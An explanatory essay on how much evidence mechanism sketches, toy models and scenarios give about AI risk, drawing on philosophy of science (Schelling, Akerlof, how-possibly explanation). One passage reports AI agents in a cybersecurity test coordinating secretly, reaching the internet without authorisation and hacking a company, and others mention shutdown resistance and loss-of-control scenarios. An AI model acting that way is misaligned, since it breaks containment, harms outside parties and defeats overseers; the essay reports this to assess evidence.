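# How much evidence simple models and mechanism sketches give about AI risk

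## What a mechanism sketch is and how AI risk arguments use one

A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts and interactions that could produce an outcome and leaves the rest blank. Philosophers of science introduced the term in writing about biology, where researchers often had a rough picture of a process years before they knew its details, and some of those pictures turned out to be wrong. Arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such sketches because nobody has yet seen the outcomes in dispute. Readers of these arguments have to decide how much, if at all, a sketch should change the probability they give to the outcome.

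### Three sketches

The staircase of intelligence puts every mind on a single scale, with animals on the lower steps, humans a little higher, and future machines far above. The best-known version comes from Tim Urban's 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why. *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Mike Industries, 2016) reproduces a passage in which a machine two steps above humans exceeds them by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.

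The picture has no unit for the height of a step, no dates, and no explanation of how a machine would move from one step to the next. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that there is a single scale. Even someone who accepts the scale still has to explain what a machine near the top would do, which matters more to a risk argument than how high the machine is.

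In the research loop, AI systems do part of the work of building better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, divide the loop into two parts: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. A sketch with only these two parts leaves out anything that would slow the loop. Chan and colleagues list four such constraints: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out; research needs computing power and data; some tasks are hard to automate; and some processes take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

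Some people expect the loop to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes so fast that years of advances arrive within months or less. The loop does not guarantee this, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement", a common name for the loop, broadly enough to include cases where the gains soon die out. The idea of an explosion does not by itself specify how strong the loop must be, where the growth would stop, or how fast progress would turn into harm. AI researchers remain divided on whether to expect one, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

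### Mechanisms, schemas and sketches

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their examples are biological. In one, a nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the far side and change the second cell's voltage. If we write the stages as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities such as releasing, diffusing and binding. If nobody knows what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation is incomplete at that step.

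A schema, in their vocabulary, is an abstract description that specialists know how to fill in. "DNA → RNA → protein" omits nearly everything, but a molecular biologist can supply the missing parts. A mechanism sketch can look much the same on paper, but nobody can supply its missing parts yet. How much detail is needed depends on the field. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds. People who model the AI research loop tend to stop at quantities such as research labour and computing power, which an engineer might want to break down further.

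The discovery of how cells make proteins, which Machamer and colleagues retell, shows that a mechanism sketch can go wrong by missing a step or by filling it in incorrectly. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that included the energy source and the site of assembly, but visibly lacked a step that put the amino acids (the building blocks of a protein) in the right order. The physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids dropped into differently shaped holes along the DNA, and James Watson moved the holes to RNA to fit the biochemical evidence that RNA was involved. His version supplied the missing step, but it was false. The RNA at the assembly sites turned out to be very similar across species whose DNA differed a great deal, so its holes could hardly have produced such different proteins.

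Machamer and colleagues conclude that a description of a mechanism can make an outcome intelligible without being correct. Chan and colleagues judge that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the existing evidence. One could have written the same about Watson's holes in 1954, so being coherent and consistent with the evidence is a lower bar than it sounds. This doesn't refute Chan and colleagues, who also use historical data on diminishing returns and some limited data on computing power, and who acknowledge that direct evidence is missing for hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes.

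Some gaps are harder to spot than Zamecnik's. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver places sketches near one end of a continuum, with an ideally complete description at the other, and warns about what he calls filler terms. Words like "encode" or "process" can indicate a kind of activity without any detail about which activity fills the role. Craver accepts these words as acknowledged placeholders, but when people forget that a word was a placeholder, they are left with "only an illusion of understanding".

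AI risk writing has verbs that can hide several steps, as when an AI "improves itself" or "takes off". One test is to replace the verb with the steps it stands for. For an AI to "improve itself", AI systems would have to propose changes to a training method, run experiments on scarce chips, find that the results hold at larger scale, and put the changes into a new training run. Each of these steps could fail separately.

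### Toy models, idealisations and scenarios

A toy model is a very simple model, but precise enough for anyone to derive its consequences. It avoids the blanks found in a sketch by using idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods or omissions that make a model simple enough to use.

Some idealisations cause few problems. In certain equations for the research loop, AI capability becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Modellers use the curve for the period when it might fit, and expect some other process to take over before that date.

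*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the common practice of treating research as a single quantity, so that enough of a weaker input can always replace a stronger one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's early GPT models. This absurd result doesn't matter for many purposes, but it matters a lot if the question is whether many cheap AI systems could replace a few outstanding researchers. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks.

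A scenario is a story of particular events in order, often with dates and named actors. For example, Mike's forum post *seeking feedback on ais x risk post for general public* describes a nine-step path to human extinction. In it, companies race and neglect safety, AI surpasses humans and then improves itself, its faulty goals go unnoticed, people lose control, and the AI removes them as an obstacle to acquiring resources. A scenario supplies details that a sketch leaves out, but those details are only one possibility among many, and the author may have made them up.

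### Drawings, stories, equations and simulations

The same idea can take several forms, and the forms differ in how much they require an author to commit to.

A drawing can be made without specifying what it measures. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, describes a line he draws in lectures. Mouse, chimp, "village idiot" and Einstein sit close together near the left end, and the line continues to the right. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky meant the distance between brain designs, which makes the close spacing reasonable because Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts. A line showing scientific achievement would be spaced differently. Yudkowsky's line has no unit, so there is no way to tell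 from it which distance is relevant.

A verbal story at least has to put events in order. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, summarizes Urban's version of the intelligence explosion, in which a system at the level of the village idiot works on improving its own intelligence, reaches Einstein's level, finds the work easier there, and makes bigger leaps. The whole claim depends on the words "easier" and "bigger". A reader can accept them without asking whether the remaining improvements have also become harder to find and, if so, which effect is stronger.

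An equation makes that question explicit. Ord uses equations in which the speed of improvement depends on the level of capability already reached, and anyone who writes one down has to specify how strong that dependence is.

In a simulation, a program applies a set of rules repeatedly, or an artificial agent acts in a small artificial world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a world would have to contain to inform an argument about human extinction, and their examples include video games.

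Craver notes that modellers can express a model as a diagram, an equation or a computer program, so turning a drawing into a program does not by itself fill any gaps in the model. It does expose some of them, because a program will not run with a missing value. The modeller has to enter a number, and others can then ask whether anyone measured it.

Public arguments usually mix the forms. Mike's post combines the nine-step scenario with Urban's staircase and a pair of growth curves. It helps to check which pieces the conclusion depends on, because sometimes it doesn't need a vivid sketch. In the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* describes AIs building smarter AIs in a feedback loop, but adds that thresholds of this kind matter little to the book's main argument. Refuting the loop would therefore do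 little to weaken that argument.

### Why the field leans on sketches

Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of many past fires, but there is no such record for severe AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Nothing like this has happened, and the report's experts range from finding it implausible to thinking it likely enough to deserve attention.

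Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should directly test the hypothesis that AI might cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it is false. Less direct tests have a milder version of the same problem, because they typically require building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues take this as a reason to look for theoretical ways to make progress.

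Researchers can still test components, such as whether a system can copy itself to another machine or whether it resists being shut down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes such results as evidence about particular capabilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. The tests give evidence about the components of a mechanism sketch, but much less about the links between them. Weak results are also hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, but attributes the rating to immature testing methods and explicitly declines to infer that the risk is low.

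Chan and colleagues describe a real incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is direct evidence that containment can fail. Permanent loss of human control would be a far more extreme outcome, and a mechanism sketch has to explain how failures like this one could lead to it.

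The research loop has more evidence behind it, because part of it is already happening. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, according to which AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August. This is evidence for the first part of the loop, in which AI does the research. There is less evidence that the extra research then speeds up progress enough for the loop to sustain itself.

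### Putting a number on a change of mind

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The prior is the credence someone holds before taking account of a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the credence they should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two: it is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule is simplest when one writes credences as odds:

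posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone gives a 10% credence to the hypothesis that AI will compress several years of AI progress into one. An AI company then publishes striking measurements of its own research speed. The person thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such measurements if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is a credence of 25%.

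The denominator matters as much as the numerator. If the person thinks there is a 50% chance that companies would publish striking measurements even with no explosion ahead, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the posterior to about 12%. The measurements are as impressive as before, but they are now only weak evidence that an explosion is coming.

Sketches fit this rule awkwardly, because a sketch is not an observation. What one observes is that somebody has managed to write down a coherent route to the outcome, and Watson managed that for a process that does not exist. Judging how much a sketch is worth therefore takes some work on either side of the arithmetic, roughly in this order:

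1. Say what is claimed. A sketch may show only how something could happen (a how-possibly explanation), or its author may mean that the thing would happen under certain conditions, or that it is likely.
2. Ask what supports that claim, and in particular why anyone should trust this model as a guide to the real world.
3. Work out the size of the update, using the likelihood ratio.
4. Look for missing features. If the argument turns on something that the model does not contain, the model cannot test it.
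5. Find the deciding quantity, the one whose value separates a dramatic result from a dull one, and see whether anyone has measured it.
6. Compare rivals that would account for the same data equally well.
7. Correct for persuasion, since a vivid story with many steps can feel more probable with each added detail while becoming less so.

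## Say what the sketch claims: that something is possible, would follow, or is likely

A sceptic and a worried forecaster can both accept the sentence "AI that does AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion" because they understand "could" differently. The sceptic may mean only that nobody can rule an explosion out, while the forecaster may mean that the research loop pushes towards one, or that one is fairly likely. Evidence that is good enough for the first claim may give almost no support to the other two, so it makes sense to establish which claim is meant before weighing the evidence. Philosophers have argued about the weakest kind of claim since the 1950s, under the name of how-possibly explanation.

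### Dray's idea and Hempel's resistance

In Carl Hempel's influential account, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and starting conditions, which shows that it had to happen. In 1957 the philosopher William Dray argued that some good explanations only show how an event that seemed impossible could have happened, by supplying a fact we had missed. Suppose a traveller in the 1980s ate breakfast in London at nine and sat in a New York office at ten the same morning. That looks impossible until we learn that Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours and that New York is five hours behind London. These facts explain how the trip was possible, but not why the traveller made it.

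Hempel denied that "how possibly" explanations were a separate kind of explanation. According to *Understanding With Models* (Verreault-Julien, 2019), he thought that "how possibly" concerns what a particular listener needs to hear, not the logic of the explanation. He did recognise potential explanations, which have the right logical form but may have false premises. Evidence for the premises brings a potential explanation closer to being an established one.

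So Dray would count the Concorde answer as a complete explanation, while Hempel would count it as at best the beginning of one. Dray also required the missing fact to be true. The Concorde could not explain a trip made in 1950, because there were no supersonic airliners then. In sketches of AI risk, the missing fact is often a conjecture, such as a future supply of cheap and competent automated researchers. Many of these sketches would therefore fail Dray's test, even though his phrase fits them well.

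### Unfinished explanation or separate kind?

Several later philosophers of biology used Dray's phrase for something closer to Hempel's idea. *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology* (Pearson 2018) describes Robert Brandon's 1990 account of how biologists explain an adaptation. A complete explanation needs evidence of five things: that selection acted on the trait, what in the environment caused the selection, that the trait is heritable, how the population was structured, and which version of the trait came first. With evidence of only some of these, biologists can explain how the trait possibly arose. David Resnik likewise treated the difference between "possibly" and "actually" as a matter of degree, and valued incomplete explanations because they suggest what to investigate next.

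In 2010 Patrick Forber revived the idea that how-possibly explanations are a separate kind, by distinguishing the questions that biologists ask. A global how-possibly explanation concerns whether some process could produce evolutionary change in an idealised population. A local one concerns whether known processes could have produced an observed outcome, given what we know about a particular real population. The distinction applies well to the research loop. A few lines of algebra may be enough to settle the global question of whether any loop of this general shape could accelerate. Whether the loop inside today's AI companies could accelerate is a local question, and answering it also requires information about the chips, data and staff they have.

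Persson (2011), in *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly*, describes three kinds of explanation that have a place in science. The first, which comes from Dray, removes an apparent impossibility, usually by requiring us to revise something we believed. The second is a potential explanation, typically one of several for the same phenomenon. The third is a partial explanation, which aims to establish that a certain mechanism could produce the phenomenon and did produce it, without filling in all the details. Permanent loss of human control has not happened, so nobody can yet give a partial explanation of it in this sense. A sketch of it can only remove an apparent impossibility or offer one of several potential routes.

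Verreault-Julien proposes looking at the form of the claim. An ordinary explanation has the form "p because q", and a how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that p because q". The second is a claim about the world and can be true or false. It is false if q could not occur. For example, the flood that young-earth creationists describe could not have occurred, so it is not a possible cause of the Grand Canyon. But a how-possibly explanation can be true even if there is no evidence that q is the actual cause. So we could be confident that a research loop is a possible route to very rapid AI progress without having a view on whether progress will take that route.

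A how-possibly explanation also has to be more than a just-so story. In Kipling's tale, the camel gets its hump because it grumpily says "Humph!", which has the grammatical form of an explanation but no connection to how humps could form. Verreault-Julien offers no general test for telling how-possibly explanations from just-so stories, but insists that anyone assessing a possibility claim should specify which kind of possibility it involves.

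*How to Explain How-Possibly* adds that showing that something is possible is different from explaining how it is possible. Human brains showed that matter can be arranged into a general intelligence long before anyone had a plausible account of how. AI risk sketches tend to describe in some detail how something could happen, but the reader has to find out whether anything supports the claim that it is possible.

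### Possible for all we know, and possible in fact

Something is epistemically possible if it may be true for all we know, and objectively possible if the world allows it, whether or not it is actually so. Verreault-Julien illustrates the difference with an example borrowed from the literature. The laws of nature permit a solid sphere of gold more than a kilometre across, although there may be none in the universe. They do not permit one of uranium, because a chain reaction would start long before it reached that size. In 1900 nobody knew this, so a giant uranium sphere was epistemically possible even though it was objectively impossible. Conversely, if we searched the whole universe and found no such gold sphere, its existence would no longer be epistemically possible but would still be objectively possible.

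Epistemic possibility depends on ignorance, so it is cheapest where we know least. The less anyone understands about future AI systems, the more stories about them will fit the evidence. When Chan and colleagues describe a coherent pathway to an intelligence explosion, consistent with existing evidence, those words taken alone express an epistemic possibility. (Their data on research and computing power are an attempt to get further.)

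An argument can slide from one sense to the other without any sentence in it looking wrong:

1. Nothing we know rules out that an AI system could rewrite itself into something far more capable.
2. So an AI system could rewrite itself into something far more capable.
3. So AI systems have the capacity for runaway self-improvement, and we should expect some of them to use it.

In line 1, "could" means only that we don't know enough to rule something out. By line 3 it means that the machines have an ability, and the argument also includes a forecast, though none of the lines gives any evidence about AI systems. Sceptics can make a similar mistake by going from "nobody has shown that this is possible" to "this is impossible". The lack of a demonstration leaves the question open, and an open question about a catastrophe may still justify spending money to find out more.

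Writing a precise model of something that is epistemically possible does not by itself show that it is objectively possible. Tan (2022), in *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling*, points out that models can be wrong about what is possible as well as what is actual. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard toy model of predators and prey, treat populations as continuous quantities, so read literally they describe an ecosystem containing fractions of an animal, which is impossible. The research-loop equations in which capability becomes infinite on a particular date have a similar problem.

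Verreault-Julien replies that nobody should read the model literally. Scientists use it as evidence for a separate claim about the world, and only that claim has to be possible. This defends many unrealistic models, but only if the modeller writes the claim down so that others can check it.

### Toy models with and without a theory behind them

Some toy models have a well-tested theory behind them. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) calls these embedded, and gives the example of a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet. Newton's laws imply that the planet in this model moves in an ellipse. The model ignores every other planet, but the same laws specify how to add their pull, so a physicist can correct the model and find out how much the omission mattered. Such a model can explain why the real planet moves as it does.

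Other toy models are free-standing, or "autonomous". One example comes from econophysics, which applies the mathematics of physics to economies. Its agents have only money, and no preferences. They meet in pairs and exchange money, as gas molecules exchange energy when they collide, and the result resembles the broad pattern of incomes in many real economies. Real people also have expectations and trade in larger groups. No established theory predicts what would happen if the model included these features, so Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that it explains only how such a pattern could arise. They make this claim about only some free-standing models.

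Models of the AI research loop are free-standing in this sense. They use equations from growth economics, but no theory nearly as well tested as Newtonian mechanics describes how extra research labour, scarce chips and the growing difficulty of discoveries combine, so a modeller who leaves out the chips has no established way to correct for the omission.

### A susceptibility that may never show itself

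In *It's not a game*, Nguyen (2019) defends free-standing models by reinterpreting their claims. On this view, a toy model need not resemble its target. Properly interpreted, it gives up precision for generality, and it can accurately ascribe to a real system a susceptibility, which is a property that disposes the system to behave in a certain way.

One of Nguyen's cases is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which sellers know whether their car is good or a "lemon" but buyers do not. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the cars are good and worth $10,000, and half are lemons worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000. Nguyen reads the model as claiming that a market in which sellers know more than buyers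 is susceptible to losing its good cars. This can be true even where plenty of good cars are sold, although a prediction that good used cars will vanish from sale would be false.

Danish data give an idea of how strongly the problem Akerlof described affects a real car market. In research summarised by the University of Copenhagen (2026), economists estimated a model from records of car sales and household finances. They estimated that buyers' inability to recognise good cars costs a seller about 12% of the purchase price in the first year, on top of 19% normal depreciation. The penalty falls to about 6% after two years and to almost nothing after eight or nine. The market does not collapse, partly because people whose income drops sell good cars anyway. The published paper, *Durables and lemons* (Blundell, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the penalty shrinks when incomes become more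 uncertain. So Akerlof was right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how badly owners need cash, which his simple story leaves out.

Even if Nguyen is right that a susceptibility is real, it may not explain anything that has happened. A wooden house is flammable, but its flammability doesn't explain why it collapsed in an earthquake. Similarly, a city might be susceptible to segregation through mild preferences about neighbours, as in Thomas Schelling's model, but actually be segregated because of discrimination in housing. The usual test is whether the outcome would still have occurred without the supposed cause. If it would have, the model describes a real disposition but gives only a how-possibly explanation.

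Many claims about AI risk are susceptibility claims, which describe what would follow if nothing interfered. One example is that capable AI systems with goals tend to acquire resources. Pointing to well-behaved systems does not refute such a claim, since something may be interfering in them. But even if the claim is true, the behaviour may not appear, or may be too weak to matter when developers are working against it.

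### What a possibility result is good for

A model that shows only that something is possible can still settle an argument about what is impossible or necessary. Animals of the same species often fight with restraint, displaying and retreating when they could injure each other. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to show how selection on individuals alone could produce this restraint. The good of the group is therefore not needed to explain it, even though an individual that fought harder might seem likely to win more.

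The simplest version is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource worth V. Hawks fight until one is injured, at a cost C. Doves display, and retreat if attacked. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets V, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each. If C is greater than V, hawks do badly once they are common, and the population settles at a share V/C of hawks, where both types do equally well. With V = 4 and C = 10, that is 40% hawks. A hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so restraint persists even though no animal acts for the good of the group.

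This refutes the argument that selection on individuals must always favour the fiercer fighter. It doesn't explain why any real species fights with restraint, and philosophers who discuss the model generally agree that it represents no actual population. Tan cites a doubt about whether it even shows that restraint could physically evolve this way. The refutation doesn't require showing that, because the argument was that one thing follows from another, and a single consistent counterexample is enough to refute it.

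A possibility result can likewise refute a general claim about AI. Suppose a critic says that a research loop can never accelerate unless companies keep adding chips. If the critic means this as a general truth about loops, one consistent model in which progress accelerates with a fixed stock of chips refutes it. The same model does not answer a critic who has measured how much real AI research depends on chips. A reader who never thought such acceleration impossible learns very little from it.

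A proof of principle shows even less, only that an approach can work at all. Pearson gives the example of Wilhelm His, a nineteenth-century biologist who built simple physical models of developing animals. Pearson argues that such models can completely answer whether a strategy of explanation suits the problem, even where they are incomplete as accounts of a particular embryo. Simple models also help people build better ones. Researchers later changed the money-exchange model so that agents save part of their money, and it matched income data more closely.

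### One sentence, four claims

"AI that does AI research will speed up AI progress" sounds like a single claim. Here are four things that someone might mean by it:

1. Possible for all we know: nothing we know rules out that AI research labour will make AI progress faster.
2. Objectively possible: the world is such that AI research labour could make AI progress faster.
3. A tendency: more AI research labour makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been, if nothing else changes.
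4. Probable: there is a 70% chance that AI progress in 2028 will be at least twice as fast as in 2026, on a stated measure, because AI does much of the research.

The claim that something is possible as far as we know needs only a competent search that finds no conflict with established facts. It would fail if, for example, someone proved that no automated system can find improvements to training methods. The claim easily passes this test today, so it should change hardly anyone's mind.

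One clear case would be enough to establish objective possibility. For example, an AI system might find a better training method that engineers use to finish the next model sooner than they would have without the AI's help. Anthropic's figures on the share of research that AI leads don't quite establish such a case, because the AI may have replaced work that people would have done just as quickly. An intelligence explosion needs much more than one such case, because a loop that gives a 5% speed-up might never give a larger one.

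Evidence for a tendency has to come from comparisons. A company could give AI researchers to some research teams and not others, keep staff and chips equal, and see which teams make more progress. The result should hold across several companies and kinds of research. Even then, the field as a whole might not speed up, because most of the gain could disappear if every team sped up and they all had to wait for the same chips.

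Claiming that an outcome is likely requires estimating the strength of everything that pushes the other way, including how quickly discoveries get harder and whether governments or companies decide to slow down. Suppose that without AI systems doing research, AI progress in 2028 would fall to 70% of its 2026 pace because the easy discoveries had run out, and that these systems make it 30% faster than that. Progress would then run at 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 of its 2026 pace, so it would have slowed down even though AI systems were speeding it up.

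## Ask why the model is a guide to what is possible

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid to represent two groups of people, then moved counters that had too few neighbors of their own kind until none needed to move. The counters ended up in separate clusters. Many social scientists concluded that a city could become racially segregated even if few of its residents wanted that. But a grid of counters is not much like a city, so why think it shows what is possible in one? The same question arises when someone writes equations for AI systems doing AI research and concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible.

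### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. He placed two kinds of counter, stars and zeros, on it at random in equal or nearly equal numbers, and left about a third of the squares empty. If too few of the counters on the eight squares around a counter are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square where enough are. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the counter leaves and the one it joins, so other counters may then have too few neighbours of their own kind and move too. The process continues until every counter has enough.

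Suppose that a counter moves away if fewer than half its neighbours are of its own kind. A counter with only two out of six leaves. A neighbour of the same kind that had three out of six now has two out of five, or 40%, so it leaves too. In Schelling's main example, 43 of the 138 counters had too few neighbours of their own kind at the start, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind. By the end the average was at least four-fifths. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order from the same starting position, two-thirds of them finished with no neighbours of the other kind, compared with about a tenth at the start.

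Many later descriptions of the model use a milder rule, under which a counter stays put if at least one-third of its neighbours are like it. Sugden ran the model on a computer in *Credible Worlds* (2000) and found a strong tendency towards sharp segregation even when the required share of like neighbours was low. In Schelling's 1971 results, by contrast, a requirement of about one-third produced only "slight" segregation when there were equal numbers of stars and zeros, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike ones. A requirement of one-half produced more than four like neighbours for every unlike one.

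Segregation rose steeply as the share of like neighbours that each counter demanded increased from about 35% to 50%, because three effects compound. A higher demand makes more counters discontented at the start, sends each of them to a place with more of its own kind, and makes each move more likely to leave others discontented. Segregation also depends on the ratio of the two kinds. When stars outnumbered zeros two to one, a demand for about a third was enough to raise the zeros' ratio of like to unlike neighbours from 1:2 to 2:1.

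So the model doesn't show that every preference, however mild, will produce striking segregation on every board. Other versions give stronger results. *Tipping and Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2011) describes one where every agent prefers a mixed neighbourhood, but complete segregation still appears almost all the time because integrated areas tip into segregation much more easily than segregated areas tip back.

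Schelling left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, and said he was not claiming they mattered less. He also doubted that the numbers from the board had any counterpart in real life. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of online research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Someone can accept that and still think Schelling found a possible cause, but they need a reason for thinking so.

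### From the board to the city

Schelling's checkerboard model shows that if people lived on a grid, came in exactly two kinds, and moved whenever too few of their neighbours were like themselves, they would end up segregated. Sugden points out that once we list every assumption in this way, we are left with a theorem that isn't about any real city. To conclude anything about Philadelphia, we also need an inductive step, like any inference from cases we have examined to cases we haven't.

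Sugden describes several kinds of inference from a model to the real world. In an explanation, we observe both the supposed cause and the effect in the real world, and the model gives us a reason to connect them. In a prediction, we observe only the cause. Arguments for an intelligence explosion are predictions, since AI systems already do some AI research but no explosion has happened. We therefore can't compare the model's outcome with a real one, as Sugden does for cities when he points out that the boundaries between groups drift over time both in the model and in reality.

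Schelling's board may work like a laboratory experiment, which shuts out disturbances to isolate one cause. The philosopher Uskali Mäki reads Schelling this way. The board leaves out collective action, zoning and large differences in income, and its locations are identical, so only the connection between individual preferences and residential patterns remains.

Sugden doubts that this describes what Schelling did, and asks what we would have to shut out of a real city, such as Norwich, to turn it into a checkerboard. Schelling invented the grid. Applying the result to the real world is also a problem, because many causes don't combine the way forces do in physics. A force makes the same contribution whatever other forces are present, so we can study it alone and add the others later. But fertiliser may double the yield of a well-watered field and do nothing for a dry one, so someone who had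 studied only well-watered fields would be wrong about its effect in a drought.

### Models as worlds that could be real

Sugden's own answer begins with ordinary induction. If we find segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Detroit, we expect to find it in Cleveland too, because the housing markets of these cities probably work in similar ways. Sugden thinks an imaginary city can be added to the list if it is credible, meaning that it could exist, given what we know about how the world works.

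A model like Schelling's can be compared to a realistic novel, in which none of the events happened but the characters behave as people like them would. The novelist can call the hero Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich without making the book less true to life. Schelling can likewise put people on squares without making his model less true to life.

For a model to be credible, its assumptions have to fit together. If the agents calculate expertly in one equation and act from habit in the next, a reader may suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result. The assumptions also have to fit what we know about real causes. Sugden thinks Schelling's model meets this requirement, since psychology and sociology give independent evidence that many people would rather not be heavily outnumbered.

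Sugden concludes that the model gives us some reason to believe that preferences of this kind cause segregation in real cities. In 2009, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff drew the weaker conclusion that a credible model describes a relevant possibility, which can change our confidence that something is necessary or impossible. A person who was sure that segregation must come from strong racial hostility should become less sure after working through Schelling's model, but would learn nothing about what happened in Detroit. Also in 2009, Sugden regretted having called Schelling's modelling strategy clearly realist, but he still defended the idea of credible worlds.

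### Credible stories about impossible things

Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, argues that this answer inherits a well-known problem about imagination. Some philosophers hold that if we can imagine a situation, we have a reason to think it is possible. But we can apparently imagine silver with an atomic number other than 47, which is impossible because having 47 protons is what makes an atom silver.

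Fiction has the same problem. Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* is about people who foresee crimes, and nothing in the story marks this as impossible. An early twentieth-century science fiction story describes a huge generator that disturbs the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. The ether doesn't exist, but a reader who didn't know that had no reason to find the story incredible.

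The comparison with novels made credibility an attractive idea, and we know roughly what it is like to find a novel credible. If a defender of credibility says that models are credible in some special sense that novels are not, they give up that comparison. We aren't familiar with the special sense in the same way, so we can't assume that we are good at recognising it.

Another option is to trust judgements of credibility only from people with the right background knowledge. This requires specifying what that knowledge is and how people acquire it. It can't be a well-tested theory of the subject, because the account is meant to cover free-standing toy models, which lack one. Michela Massimi, writing about models in physics, has suggested that what we conceive should at least be consistent with the known laws of nature. Sjölin Wirling grants that knowledge of these laws could guide judgements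 about physical possibility, but thinks that this is the wrong kind of possibility for most toy models. Schelling, for example, was not trying to show that the laws of physics permit tolerant people to live apart. Economics and biology have few laws of their own to use instead, and those have exceptions.

This objection seems decisive if credibility depends only on how coherent a story is, as Sjölin Wirling, following Grüne-Yanoff, understands it. It is weaker against Sugden's version, which also requires the story to fit known causes and so excludes the ether story for a modern reader. But then the support for the claim of possibility comes from the evidence about causes, and the feeling that the story is true adds very little.

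### Different systems with the same large-scale behaviour

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend models that barely resemble their targets. In one of their examples, the lattice gas automaton, identical particles hop between the points of a regular grid and scatter off one another according to a few simple rules. Water molecules don't move this way, but the average flow of a large number of these particles is very close to that of a real fluid.

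Batterman and Rice think a very crude model can be a good guide to other systems in the same universality class. A universality class is a group of systems that behave alike on a large scale although their details differ, and physicists can sometimes show mathematically which details make no difference. On this account, it doesn't matter that a board is unlike a city, provided that both belong to the same class.

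Someone has to establish that the model and its target belong to the same universality class. Outside physics, this usually requires observing the real system, because the mathematical methods are not available. Sjölin Wirling (2022), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, notes that Rice describes class membership in terms of similar patterns of large-scale behaviour, so his account may rely on a resemblance between model and target after all.

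A simple model is least helpful when the large-scale behaviour is what we want to find out, because we can't check the model against it. People had long watched water flow, so they could check that grid simulations of water behaved like it. Even when a model reproduces a real pattern, the pattern may have a different cause. Residential clusters, for example, can result from housing discrimination as well as from people's preferences about their neighbours.

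### Horses and fences

Sjölin Wirling's own proposal extends Sònia Roca-Royes's account of how we know about everyday possibilities. In one example, a buyer wonders whether a young horse called Joey can jump a 1.3-metre fence. Joey has never tried, but Clover and Milton, horses of the same breed and size, do it regularly, which is a good reason to think that Joey can too. Roca-Royes calls such horses epistemic counterparts of Joey, meaning that they resemble him in the respects that matter for the question. A different question may need different counterparts. Clover has had a foal, but that doesn't show that Joey, a stallion, could have one.

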